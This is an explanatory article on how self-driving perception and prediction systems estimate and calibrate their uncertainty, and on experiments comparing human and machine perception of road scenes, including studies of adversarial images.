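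Object detection is hard to score because, according to Hess (2025) in *Pensieve Perception*, a detector has to estimate the number of objects and each one's class, position and size, and the scorer doesn't know which predicted box belongs to which real object. Two boxes near one child might be a correct detection and a false alarm, or two poor guesses. Hess treats all the objects in a scene as a single random set and scores the probability of the whole set, so a missed pedestrian also counts against the detector.

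### Ways to make a network report doubt

The simplest method gives the network an extra output, a variance σ² for each quantity it estimates. The detector in *Query2Uncertainty* by Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) learns its variances from a training penalty of this form:

error² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

A larger variance, σ², shrinks the first term of the loss and raises the second. Over many examples, the total is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error, so the network learns how large its errors usually are. This works for uncertainty that is present in the training data, such as the vague outline of a distant cyclist. In a scene unlike the training data, the network's squared errors may be much larger than the variance it predicts.

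The networks in an ensemble are trained separately from different random starting values. If five networks all put the chance of a pedestrian near 50%, the image itself is probably ambiguous, which is outcome uncertainty. If two give 95% and three give 5%, the networks have learned different things, which points to model uncertainty. The method assumes that the networks' outputs will differ on anything the training data did not cover. This assumption can fail because the networks usually share training data, so five networks trained without any overturned trucks may all label one a car. Running five networks also takes about five times the computation.

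Dropout sampling runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, on the assumption that the answers vary more when the network is more uncertain. However, the amount of variation also depends on how much of the network the developer chooses to switch off.

Researchers disagree about whether dropout or an ensemble is better. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) notes that ensembles are regarded as a gold standard. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) weighted a driving model's errors on recorded data by the model's uncertainty, then tested how well the result predicted its driving score. The correlation was 0.69 with dropout and 0.80 with an ensemble. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) reports the opposite for networks that simulate a bumper in a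 crash. An ensemble of ten networks had a smaller average error than dropout, but its ranges, which extended two standard deviations either side of its predictions, contained only 42% of the true values. In a normal distribution, they would contain about 95%. The dropout ranges contained all the true values, so they were probably wider than necessary. Simulating a bumper is very different from interpreting a road scene, but the result suggests that an ensemble's ranges may be unreliable even when its average prediction is accurate.

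Evidential networks need only one pass to estimate uncertainty. For each of K classes, the network outputs an amount of evidence, e. If S is K plus the total evidence, the belief in a class is e / S and the undecided share is K / S. With three classes and no evidence, the undecided share is 3/3, or 100%. With 27 units of evidence for "pedestrian" and none for the others, the belief in a pedestrian is 27/30, or 90%, and the undecided share is 3/30, or 10%. The undecided share plays the same role as the undecided mass in an occupancy grid. This method relies on unfamiliar objects producing little evidence, but ordinary training doesn't enforce this, so a statue can still produce plenty of evidence for "pedestrian".

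### Calibration in bad weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them on about 3,100 images of fog, rain, snow and night. Between clear weather and night, YOLO11m's average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed objects and false alarms) fell from 0.68 to 0.32, and the share of people it detected fell from 55% to 36%. Its calibration error nevertheless improved, from 2.1% to 1.4%. A planner could therefore have relied on the scores of the boxes it received at night and still had no box for almost two thirds of the people.

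Two other designs were poorly calibrated in clear weather and worse in rain or at night. Faster R-CNN's calibration error rose from 20% in clear weather to 28% in rain, and DETR's rose from 44% to 58% at night. DETR's average precision was only 0.28 in clear weather, so its figures may reflect a poor training run more than its design. The bad-weather images also came from a different dataset, so weather may not account for the whole change.

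Developers can correct a detector's scores after training by comparing them with outcomes on held-out data and fitting a rule to adjust them. In the example above, such a rule would turn the 95% into 80%. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested several of these rules on nuScenes. The best standard one was isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never reverses the order of the scores. Fitting a separate function for each class cut a camera-based detector's calibration error from 8.6% to 3.0%.

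The researchers then degraded the sensor data with ten kinds of simulated corruption, such as snow and altered brightness. The uncorrected error rose to 13.0%, and the error with the same staircases rose to 7.4%. Correction still helped, but a rule that lowers 95% to 80% makes the same change in snow, where the detector may be right only 60% of the time. The error fell only slightly further, to 7.2%, when the researchers added a measure of how familiar each object's features were.

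Ensembles of six networks and dropout with six passes did no better than the uncorrected detector, with errors of 9.1% and 9.5% on clean data. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this to the step that merges the six sets of boxes, because it also combines small neighboring objects such as traffic cones.

Some networks' stated uncertainty hardly rises when their accuracy falls. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) describes detectors trained on photographs and tested on unusual depictions, including tattoos. On tattoos, average precision fell by 76% for Faster R-CNN and 69% for a newer design, RT-DETR. The entropy of Faster R-CNN's output, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities, nearly doubled, while RT-DETR's barely rose. Tattoos are an extreme test for a road detector, but a planner that relied on rising uncertainty to detect failures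 would have had little warning from RT-DETR.

Recalibrating a detector's confidence scores does not improve its ability to detect objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from two earlier studies that recalibration can correct the scores in fog while the positions of the bounding boxes still get worse. It adds that detection thresholds tuned on ordinary data do not guarantee any particular rate of missed objects once conditions change.

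### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a region around the output of any predictor that is guaranteed to contain the true value with a chosen probability. Developers run the predictor on held-out cases and sort its errors by size. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, they take the 90th smallest error, say 1.8 meters, and draw a circle of that radius around each new predicted position. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, so there is a 90% chance that it is one of the 90 smallest and that the true position is inside the circle.

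The argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their probabilities. It doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or the predictor to be good, since a poor predictor gets larger circles. The method works well when exchangeability holds. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), it brought the coverage of both an ensemble and a dropout model close to the 95% target.

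The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases, so a predictor could reach 90% coverage overall with 99% on straight roads and 60% at intersections. In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore calibrated predictions separately for four kinds of driving, using nuPlan, a dataset of more than 1,300 hours of real driving. They measured errors along the route and sideways from it, and modeled how errors at successive moments depend on each other, so that one region could cover a whole eight-second path.

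| Scenario | Coverage, 90% target | Average region | Coverage, 95% target | Average region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 m² | 99.0% | 529 m² |
| Pickup and drop-off areas | 92.8% | 118 m² | 96.5% | 390 m² |
| Lane change | 88.3% | 233 m² | 93.7% | 657 m² |
| Intersection | 91.6% | 691 m² | 95.8% | 1,313 m² |

Coverage is close to the targets, though lane changes fall just short of both. But the regions can be too large to plan around. At an intersection, a region of 691 square meters covers as much road as 200 meters of a traffic lane, and a car that had to stay out of it could hardly cross. Using a looser 80% target and a risk limit they chose themselves, Shu and colleagues judge intersection forecasts usable for only 1.1 of the eight seconds. The scoring is also generous. The predictor outputs several possible paths, and a planner doesn't know in advance which one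 will be right, but a case counts as covered if the region around any one of them contains the entire real path.

Exchangeability fails when road conditions change. If the held-out cases come from dry roads, errors on wet roads will tend to be larger, and fewer than 90% of them will fit in the circle. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes a way to correct for this by weighting each held-out case by how common such cases are in the new conditions relative to the old. If rain made up 5% of the held-out data and makes up 50% of a new drive, each rainy case gets a weight of 10. The developer has to know those frequencies, and the probability of each outcome given the same inputs must not have changed. Weighting can't correct for snow if the held-out data contain none. Another version gives more weight to recent cases, which suits gradual changes better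 than sudden ones, such as a fog bank.

Some shifts between calibration and test data matter much more than others. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses a simple predictor that assumes every vehicle keeps its speed and heading. Moving from Boston to Singapore barely changed its errors, with a 90th percentile of 23.9 meters in one city and 23.7 in the other. Calibrating on straight driving and testing on turns was a more serious shift, and a correction for it gave 90.5% coverage against a target of 90%. Cameras may be more sensitive to a new city. When Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and corrected their camera detector in Boston, its calibration error in Singapore was 5.1%, compared with 3.0% in their main test, although the Boston detector also had less training data.

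According to *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025), a car can cause distribution shift by acting on its conformal regions, because other road users then behave differently than they did in the calibration data. For example, wide regions may make a car hesitate at a merge, so other drivers go first more often than they did in the recordings. The paper proposes alternating between driving and recalibrating until the regions stop changing.

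### Driving on stated doubt

Another test is whether a car drives better when it acts on its stated uncertainty. Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this on a real driverless racing car that follows tracks marked with traffic cones. A network classified the track ahead into seven layouts, from a hard left to a hard right, and could assign belief to a set such as "medium or hard left". It classified 75.5% of 184 test images correctly, compared with 67.9% for a standard network. Its stated uncertainty was also higher on 268 deliberately confusing images, some with fallen cones.

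The car slowed in steps as the entropy rose, and stopped at 2.6 bits. On a normal track it slowed briefly at difficult bends, and on a track with fallen and random cones it slowed for most of the run. The thresholds look permissive, since the car could drive at full speed up to 2.2 bits, which is like being undecided between four or five equally likely layouts out of seven. Manchingal and colleagues show that the mechanism works on real hardware, but they report the car's speeds and not how many mistakes the slowing prevented.

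Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025), in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured how using an uncertainty estimate affects driving in the CARLA simulator. Their planner, a diffusion model, refines a set of random numbers into a path for the next two seconds. It does this with 128 different sets, producing 128 paths for the same scene. The car follows one of them, but brakes if the variance in speed across the 128 paths exceeds a threshold. The best threshold was a variance of 0.4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 meters per second.

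The simulator's driving score combines the percentage of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. On the LAV benchmark, the braking rule raised the average score from 76.4 to 78.1. Scores varied by four or five points from run to run. With 27 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is at least 1.2 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Collisions with vehicles fell from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometer, but more trips ran out of time. On a second benchmark with denser traffic, collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometer, but the score dropped from 62.6 to 61.9 because the car completed less of its routes.

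Some evidence suggests that the rule did more than slow the car down. Simply driving up to 1 kilometer per hour slower gave a similar gain on LAV, but with more timeouts. Of the 100 most uncertain moments in one full run of the second benchmark, 83 involved other road users. However, the paper reports a variance above 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of about 700,000 frames on that benchmark. That would be at most seven frames, too few to explain a change in the collision rate, so the percentage may be a misprint.

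Wintel and colleagues acknowledge that variance cannot separate outcome uncertainty from model uncertainty, and that their planner failed to anticipate some dangerous situations. All 128 paths in the ensemble come from one network and one reading of the sensors. If that network fails to detect a pedestrian, the paths can be nearly identical and all run straight through where the pedestrian is standing.

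### Generative world models

Generative world models also produce many futures for one scene. An autoencoder in the model compresses each frame into a compact code and can rebuild the frame from it. Another part continues the sequence of codes, and different random numbers lead to different continuations. Ma and colleagues list several variants: GAIA-2 generates matching views from several cameras, UniSim lets a user interact with the scene, and OccWorld predicts which parts of three-dimensional space will be occupied.

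A planner can use such a model to generate the likely results of braking or changing lanes before choosing between them. Engineers can use one to create rare scenes, as Waymo does, or to let driving software drive inside a generated world that responds to its actions. To estimate risk this way, they need generated events to occur as often as they do in reality. If the car ahead brakes hard in 3% of real cases and 0.5% of generated ones, a simulated test will include that hazard only one-sixth as often as it should. Engineers who deliberately generate extra dangerous scenes must then recalibrate the probabilities, as Ma and colleagues note.

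A self-driving system's stated probabilities are difficult to check because each real moment happens only once. If a recorded car braked, the recording doesn't show whether the chance of braking was 5% or 95%. *DriveOddsBench* by Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gets around this by pooling many recordings.

The researchers took 200 eight-second front-camera clips from Argoverse 2, a public dataset of driving recorded in US cities. Eleven models, four general and seven built for driving, each generated 16 continuations of every clip from all or part of its first two seconds, for a total of 35,200 videos. Tracking software measured quantities such as the gap to the car ahead after four seconds and how far the camera car had moved. Its typical error for that gap was 1.3 meters on separate recordings. The researchers passed each real video through the model's autoencoder before measuring it, so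 that video artifacts would not be mistaken for wrong forecasts. They fixed their main hypotheses and analysis before measuring any test video.

### The rank test

For one history, there are 17 measurements of the gap, 16 generated and one real. If the model generates gaps with the right probabilities, the real gap is simply a seventeenth draw from the same distribution. Each of the 17 is then equally likely to be the smallest, so the real one is the smallest with a probability of 1/17. The same goes for the largest. It cannot be both, so the probability that it lies outside the range of all 16 generated gaps is

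1/17 + 1/17 = 2/17 = 11.8%

Conformal prediction relies on this same symmetry, which is used here to test a model. The result is the same for a quiet street and a busy junction, whatever the distribution of gaps in each, so the researchers could pool all 200 histories. They had to resolve ties at random and keep every generated video, since discarding the bad ones would break the symmetry.

The real outcome fell outside all 16 generated futures in 28% of cases for the best model, Orbis 2, and 61% for the worst. In one example, chosen to show the failure, the car ahead braked in reality but in none of Orbis 2's 16 futures. When the researchers treated one generated video as the real one, it fell outside the others no more often than expected, so the measuring software did not cause the high rates. With only two futures per history, the real outcome fell outside them just 1.1 to 1.3 times as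 often as expected, so a developer who generates only a few could miss the problem.

Predicted futures can miss reality because they are too similar to each other or because they are all shifted the same way. Orbis 2, Cosmos3-Nano and ReWorld-Video missed in both directions, which indicates too little variety. Epona mostly placed the car ahead too far away, and VaViM placed it too close. The largest shifts were in the camera car's own motion. For five models the shift reached its full size within 0.8 seconds, so they must have started with the wrong speed. One of them, Vista, receives only a single frame, which gives little information about the car's speed. A well-calibrated model would therefore predict a wide range of speeds, but Vista's range missed the actual distance traveled in at least 70% of histories.

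Liu and colleagues also divided the average distance between two generated values by the average distance from a generated value to the real one. A well-calibrated model would have a ratio of 1 with any number of samples, but the eleven models' ratios ranged from 0.36 to 0.79.

### How a forecast that ignores the scene can pass

A forecast can pass the rank test without using the video. Suppose the car ahead stops in half of the histories, leaving a gap of around 10 meters, and drives on in the other half, leaving around 40. A forecast that always draws half its gaps from each group ignores any evidence in the video, such as a brake light. The real gap ranks among the lower values when the car stops and among the higher ones when it drives on. Over all histories these errors cancel and every rank is equally common, so the forecast passes.

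A proper score penalizes a forecast that ignores the video. One such score, the continuous ranked probability score, is the average distance from the forecast values to the real one, minus half the average distance between two values drawn independently from the forecast. Lower is better. If the real gap is 12 meters, a forecast that ignores the video and is split evenly between 10 and 40 meters scores 15 − 7.5 = 7.5. A forecast that uses the video and is split evenly between 10 and 14 meters scores 2 − 1 = 1.

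| Model | Real outcome outside all 16 | Spread ratio | Error removed relative to a scene-blind forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbis 2 | 28.0% | 0.76 | 56% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 29.5% | 0.70 | 45% |
| ReWorld-Video | 30.2% | 0.79 | 37% |
| Wan2.1-VACE | 40.6% | 0.66 | 34% |
| DrivingWorld | 42.4% | 0.63 | 18% |
| Cosmos3-Edge | 43.8% | 0.67 | 6% |
| Epona | 49.5% | 0.57 | 26% |
| LTX-2.5 | 50.2% | 0.50 | 30% |
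| Vista | 51.2% | 0.49 | −17% |
| VaViM | 54.5% | 0.36 | −30% |
| DriveLaW-Video | 61.2% | 0.42 | 12% |

Nine of the models therefore extract useful information from the video, although their probabilities are wrong. The other two did worse than a forecast that ignores the video. VaViM's result covers only two of the five kinds of scene, because the software could not reliably measure the other three. Larger models were not consistently better. Orbis 2, which has 1 billion parameters, beat models with 16 and 22 billion.

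### From video models to commercial cars

These results do not directly describe the software that steers commercial cars, because Liu and colleagues tested general video models and research models, not robotaxi companies' own prediction software. The models had at most two seconds of video from one camera, plus past positions in two cases, whereas a Waymo also has lidar, radar and a detailed map. Many driving systems also predict tracks or occupancy instead of generating video.

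The test also covers only open-loop forecasts, in which each model predicts several seconds ahead once and nothing the car does can change the outcome. A car on the road revises its forecast many times a second, so if it wrongly predicts the gap four seconds ahead, it can correct the error long before then. Its planner can also leave extra room to compensate for an overconfident predictor. Neither safeguard is evidence that commercial predictors are well calibrated, and a late correction may leave too little distance to brake.

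The findings apply more directly to safety testing. If a company estimates how often its cars would crash using generated video that contains too few sudden stops, the estimate will probably be too low, no matter how well the driving software handles the stops that do appear.

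## Experiments comparing human and machine perception

Checking forecasts against recorded outcomes can show that software is overconfident. To learn whether a human driver would have made the same mistake, researchers have to test people too. Psychologists have measured what drivers expect, notice and miss, mostly with dashcam videos and driving simulators. Other researchers give people and neural networks the same images and compare their errors.

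### Expecting what is out of sight

Infants of about five months expect a hidden object to go on existing, which psychologists call object permanence. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested people and models on this and related expectations, using 1,416 computer-generated videos in which something passes out of view. Half of the videos contain an impossible event, such as an object that has vanished when the view clears. Three people rated each video, and on the main set their majority verdict was right 96.4% of the time. The best of eight models, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5% in the best of several runs, where guessing would score 50%.

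Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have similar trouble. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes a test in which a moving screen covers three objects and then uncovers them. One recent generator, Seedance 2.5, produced a video in which the objects suddenly appeared from an empty area when the screen moved away.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested when the video model V-JEPA 2 stops predicting that a hidden object is still there. The model's encoder converts video into numerical codes, and its predictor fills in the codes for regions it isn't given. They hid a moving ball and compared the predictor's output for the hidden region with the encoder's codes for two complete videos, one with the ball still there and one with it gone. In one version of the model, the output was closer to the codes for the video with the ball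 in 92% of scenes when the ball had just disappeared, but in none 0.27 seconds later. A car at 20 miles per hour travels 2.4 meters in that time.

For at least 3.5 seconds, a simple classifier could still work out from the encoder's codes whether a closed box contained a ball. After 3,000 extra training steps on artificial scenes with boxes, the predictor's output favored the ball being in the box in every test scene, up from 5% of them. The failure therefore came largely from how developers had trained the predictor. Driving software does not have to learn object permanence, because a tracker can keep extending a child's track after a van hides her, until a programmed time limit deletes it.

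People the driver has not yet seen are a harder problem. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023) presents a mathematical model of a driver approaching a parked bus that may hide a pedestrian. The modeled driver prefers to travel at the speed limit but also to avoid conflicts and hard braking. It slows enough to stop gently if needed, then speeds up once it can see behind the bus. Nyberg and colleagues' planner behaves similarly, using a set of possible hidden road users.

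*Game-based situation awareness training for child and adult cyclists* reports that novice drivers have more difficulty recognizing hazards that have not yet developed than experienced drivers do. *Hazard Perception, Presence, and Simulation Sickness* cites evidence that the advantage of experience is greatest when a hazard is hidden but predictable. Experience doesn't prevent every crash involving a hidden hazard. In the United States from 2005 to 2009, something blocked the driver's view of the pedestrian in 13% of pedestrian crashes and 17% of pedestrian deaths, according to federal figures in *Contingent negative variation during a modified cueing task in simulated driving*. After a crash, drivers often say that the other person seemed to come out of nowhere, which *The illusion of absence* compares to the experience of watching a magic trick.

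### Reading people and places

Drivers also use what they know about why people move. *Attentional Differences in a Driving Hazard Perception Task in Adults with Autism* used ten videos in which the hazard was a clearly visible person. In one, a man jogs across the road to join a friend who has waved from the other side. A driver who notices the wave has reason to expect the man to cross even before he starts moving. A predictor that receives only his position and speed lacks this information, although a network trained on camera images could in principle learn to use the wave.

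In *When do real road hazards become predictable?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) measured how early cues in a road scene help drivers predict a hazard. They showed 24 licensed drivers 0.36-second excerpts from 174 dashcam videos of collisions and near-collisions. After each excerpt, the drivers clicked where they thought the likeliest hazard was. Some excerpts came from two seconds before the first visible sign of the impending collision, some from half a second before it, and the rest from when the sign appeared or later. Accuracy rose at each later time point, with the largest gain between two seconds and half a second before the first sign. The drivers were therefore using information in the scene before the hazard itself was visible.

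The clicks also correlated moderately (0.52) with where another group of 30 drivers had looked while watching the same videos. This suggests that drivers look where they expect trouble. Training also seems to affect where they look. *Self-explaining roads*, a review of research on vision and road design, reports that experienced drivers scan more widely from side to side than novices. In one study, all drivers looked at conspicuous objects, but only the experienced ones looked at inconspicuous objects that were crucial for driving.

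*Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* cites several studies in which novices saw hazards about as soon as experienced drivers but took longer to respond. Response time also depended on how risky drivers judged the hazard to be. Similarly, a car's detector can find a pedestrian promptly while its predictor assigns too low a probability to the pedestrian entering the road.

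### What a driver gets from one glance

Wolfe, Fridman and colleagues (2017), in *Perceiving the Roadway in the Blink of an Eye*, found that people begin to understand a road scene within about 100 milliseconds, although safe driving requires a longer look. A later MIT experiment measured how much video drivers need to detect a hazard and choose how to respond. According to MIT News' *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards*, the researchers showed 49 people snippets of dashcam video between flashes of visual noise, lengthening the next snippet after a wrong answer and shortening it after a right one. Drivers aged 20 to 25 needed 220 milliseconds to detect a hazard and 388 to choose which way to steer, while those aged 55 to 69 needed 403 and 605.

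These figures measure viewing time, and moving a foot or turning a wheel takes longer. MIT News cites other studies in which attentive drivers took about 1.5 seconds to physically avoid a hazard after detecting it. At 20 miles per hour, a car travels 13 meters in that time. Waiting for three matching frames delays software by only 0.2 seconds, so if its detector finds the hazard, a self-driving car can start braking well before a person would.

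A quick glance is also less reliable for detecting some road users than others. Guidi, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2024), in *Seeing the truck, but missing the cyclist*, blurred dashcam videos to imitate uncorrected eyesight and measured the viewing time people needed to reach 80% accuracy. Strong blur added 176 milliseconds to the time needed for pedestrians, cyclists and animals but made little difference for vehicles. Camera-based detectors also have more trouble with small objects than with large ones, so people and machines share this weakness to some extent. Sanocki, Islam and colleagues (2015), in *Rapid scene perception with tragic consequences*, found that observers taking quick glances missed pedestrians and cyclists more often when there was more traffic around them.

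### Missing what is in plain view

A driver can look straight at a road and fail to notice someone on it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness when it happens because the driver's attention is on something else. In the classic demonstration, viewers counted passes in a ball game, and most missed a woman with an umbrella walking across the court.

Pammer and colleagues tested this with road scenes, in an experiment described in *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*. Participants viewed photographs taken from inside a car, each shown for 1.5 seconds, and judged whether the situation was safe. One photograph contained an unexpected person. 10% of participants didn't report seeing anyone when the person was a child running toward the road, compared with more than half when it was an adult or child standing close to the road. Searching for danger evidently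 didn't prevent the effect. Still photographs probably exaggerate it, though, because a child's movement would attract attention on a real street.

In a "looked but failed to see" crash, a driver checks a junction and then pulls out in front of a clearly visible vehicle. *The 'Saw but Forgot' error* reports simulator experiments in which drivers pulling out at a junction failed to report an approaching motorcycle on 13% to 18% of occasions. They failed to report cars significantly less often. Eye tracking showed no substantial difference between how they looked at the motorcycles they reported and at those they didn't. However, they made more head movements and waited longer after first looking at a motorcycle when they then failed to report it.

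The researchers conclude that drivers sometimes saw the motorcycle and then forgot it while checking the other direction. They acknowledge that looking at something doesn't prove that the driver took it in. Another simulator study fits either explanation. In *Change blindness in simulated driving in individuals with homonymous visual field loss*, researchers altered one side of an intersection while the driver was looking toward the other. Some drivers with normal sight and some with impaired sight failed to notice the change.

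A self-driving car is much less prone to this kind of error. Its cameras cover both directions at once, and its tracker doesn't drop a motorcycle because a truck has appeared on the other side. It can still lose a visible motorcycle if the detection score falls below a threshold, or if the tracker assigns the detection to the wrong vehicle. Those failures depend on the image and the software's settings, while a driver's errors depend partly on what else the driver is doing, so they will tend to occur in different situations.

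People also have limited means of judging speed. A driver waiting at a junction sees oncoming vehicles almost head-on, so the main visual cue to their speed is how fast their images grow. For a vehicle of width w, distance d and speed v, the angle that it fills grows at a rate of about

w × v / d²

radians per second. A motorcycle 0.8 meters wide, 100 meters away and approaching at 15 meters per second grows by 0.0012 radians, or 0.07 degrees, each second. A car 1.8 meters wide at the same distance and speed grows more than twice as fast. A driver relying on this cue could therefore take the motorcycle to be slower than it is. This calculation gives only the strength of the cue, not the rate at which drivers misread it, but radar avoids the problem by measuring approach speed directly.

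### Whether people and networks fail on the same images

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on completely different images. Geirhos and Meding (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure for this called error consistency. It starts with the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Accurate observers will often agree in this sense by chance, so the formula corrects for it:

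error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a network each classify 90 of 100 images correctly. Error consistency treats them as agreeing on an image if both are right or both are wrong, even if one wrong answer is "truck" and the other is "dog". If their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the images. If they fail on the same ten images, they agree on 100% and their error consistency is 1. If they share five of their ten errors, both are wrong on five images and right on 85, so they agree on 90%. Their error consistency is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

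Geirhos and Meding found that convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition, made remarkably consistent errors, even when their architectures differed. But the networks' errors were little more consistent with people's than expected by chance. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) extended the comparison to children. As the researchers added more noise to images, people's errors became more consistent with each other. Children tended to fail on the same noisy images as adults, but the networks failed on different ones.

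In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that newer networks based on self-attention, which relates distant parts of an image directly, make errors more like people's than convolutional networks do. They also report that the largest networks outperformed people on some kinds of noisy image but still made systematically different errors from people.

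In driver assistance, it can be useful for the software and the driver to make different errors. If the software and an attentive driver each miss 10% of hazards independently, both miss only 1%, but if they miss the same hazards, both miss 10%. However, drivers find it harder to anticipate when the software will need help if its errors differ from their own. The similarity between different networks' errors is a problem in a driverless fleet, because a backup network may fail on the same image as the main one.

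### Shape and texture

One proposed reason these errors differ is that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in 2018 with altered photographs, such as one with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The shape-bias score is the share of shape answers ("cat" in this example) among answers that match either the shape or the texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that people typically chose the shape about 95% of the time, while ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, typically chose the texture on 70% to 80% of trials.

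Many recent networks still favor texture over shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compared standard networks, self-attention networks and large vision-language models with people, including children aged four to six, who chose the shape 88% of the time. A ResNet-50 that the researchers trained on images that changed in the way a child's vision develops favored shape more than any of the existing models and came close to the human level. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also found that standard networks, tested on a dataset of small images, mostly followed texture. Using language to guide their training shifted them markedly toward shape. The preference for texture thus depends heavily on training.

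Researchers have criticized the test. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the texture from the background of the test images raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as special training did. The networks had not changed, so a higher score need not mean that a network represents shapes better. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), people were asked to identify the shapes and textures in the standard images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. With redesigned images, the scores rose to 0.98 and 0.80. People's preference for shape in the standard test may therefore partly reflect badly drawn textures.

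A self-driving car whose detector depends on texture could misclassify an object with an unusual surface, such as a van covered in a photograph of a forest. A person would normally recognize the van by its outline. Lidar reduces the risk of misclassification because it measures the van's shape directly. A car with only cameras depends more on which visual features its network has learned to use.

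### Adversarial images shown to people

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on whether adversarial perturbations, which often look like faint noise, affect human perception. Researchers had long assumed that people were immune. The team designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once and gave the networks an extra layer that blurred images toward the edges as the eye does, which they hoped would make the perturbations more likely to affect people. The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing noise, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

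The perturbations were visible, changing pixel values by up to 32 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, so they might have caused mistakes simply by making the images worse. To check this, the researchers also tested each perturbation flipped upside down. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on perturbed images than on images with the flipped perturbation.

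In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an image of an airplane perturbed toward "dog" and have to choose "cat" or "dog". They chose the targeted label more often than chance, so the perturbations must have contained something that resembled the targeted class to people as well as to networks.

With unlimited time, people generally identified the perturbed images correctly. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain's feedback connections may correct the error during a long look, when they have more time to act. Or people may be vulnerable to other perturbations that these networks can't be used to find.

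Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could predict a network's wrong answers. In their first experiment, about 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns that a network had labeled as familiar objects. For each pattern, they chose between the network's label and a random label from the same set. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, where chance was 50%. Participants were also above chance when they chose from all 48 labels, and when the researchers asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine.

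The researchers extended the method to altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise, and three-dimensional objects with misleading surfaces. Each time, more than 80% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. That figure sounds stronger than it is because it includes people who agreed only slightly more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* argues that people were instead making educated guesses from superficial features such as color. When its experiments controlled the choice of images and labels, agreement fell to near chance.

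Zhou and Firestone accept that participants probably didn't recognize most of the images spontaneously. They distinguish between looking *like* something and looking *to be* it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, but a network that must choose from a fixed list cannot express the difference. Softmax scores for unfamiliar objects have the same limitation.

Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller perturbations and let people look for as long as they liked. In one experiment, they made two versions of a photograph, such as one of an omelet, and perturbed one version toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". Participants had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Since both versions showed the same omelet, neither answer was correct, so even a slight influence from the perturbations could affect the choice.

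People chose the image that the perturbation predicted slightly more often than chance. The effect was measurable even with changes of only two steps out of 255, when people chose the predicted image on 52% of trials. A network that the researchers had not used to design the perturbations did so on 85.3%. The effect on people grew with larger perturbations, but they still made few mistakes when asked to classify a single image.

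Adversarial perturbations affect people as well as neural networks, but the effect on people is much smaller. A tiny bias in a forced choice between two pictures of omelets wouldn't make a driver mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A similar perturbation can completely change a network's answer, and attackers exploit this by putting deceptive patterns on real signs.

### Separating ability from the limits of a test

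Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers often read too much into differences between human and machine results on the same test. The article borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, what a person or machine does in a particular situation. For example, infants stare longer at an object that appears to float, which suggests that they expect objects to fall. When they drop their toys, poor control of their hands is therefore a better explanation than not knowing that the toys will fall.

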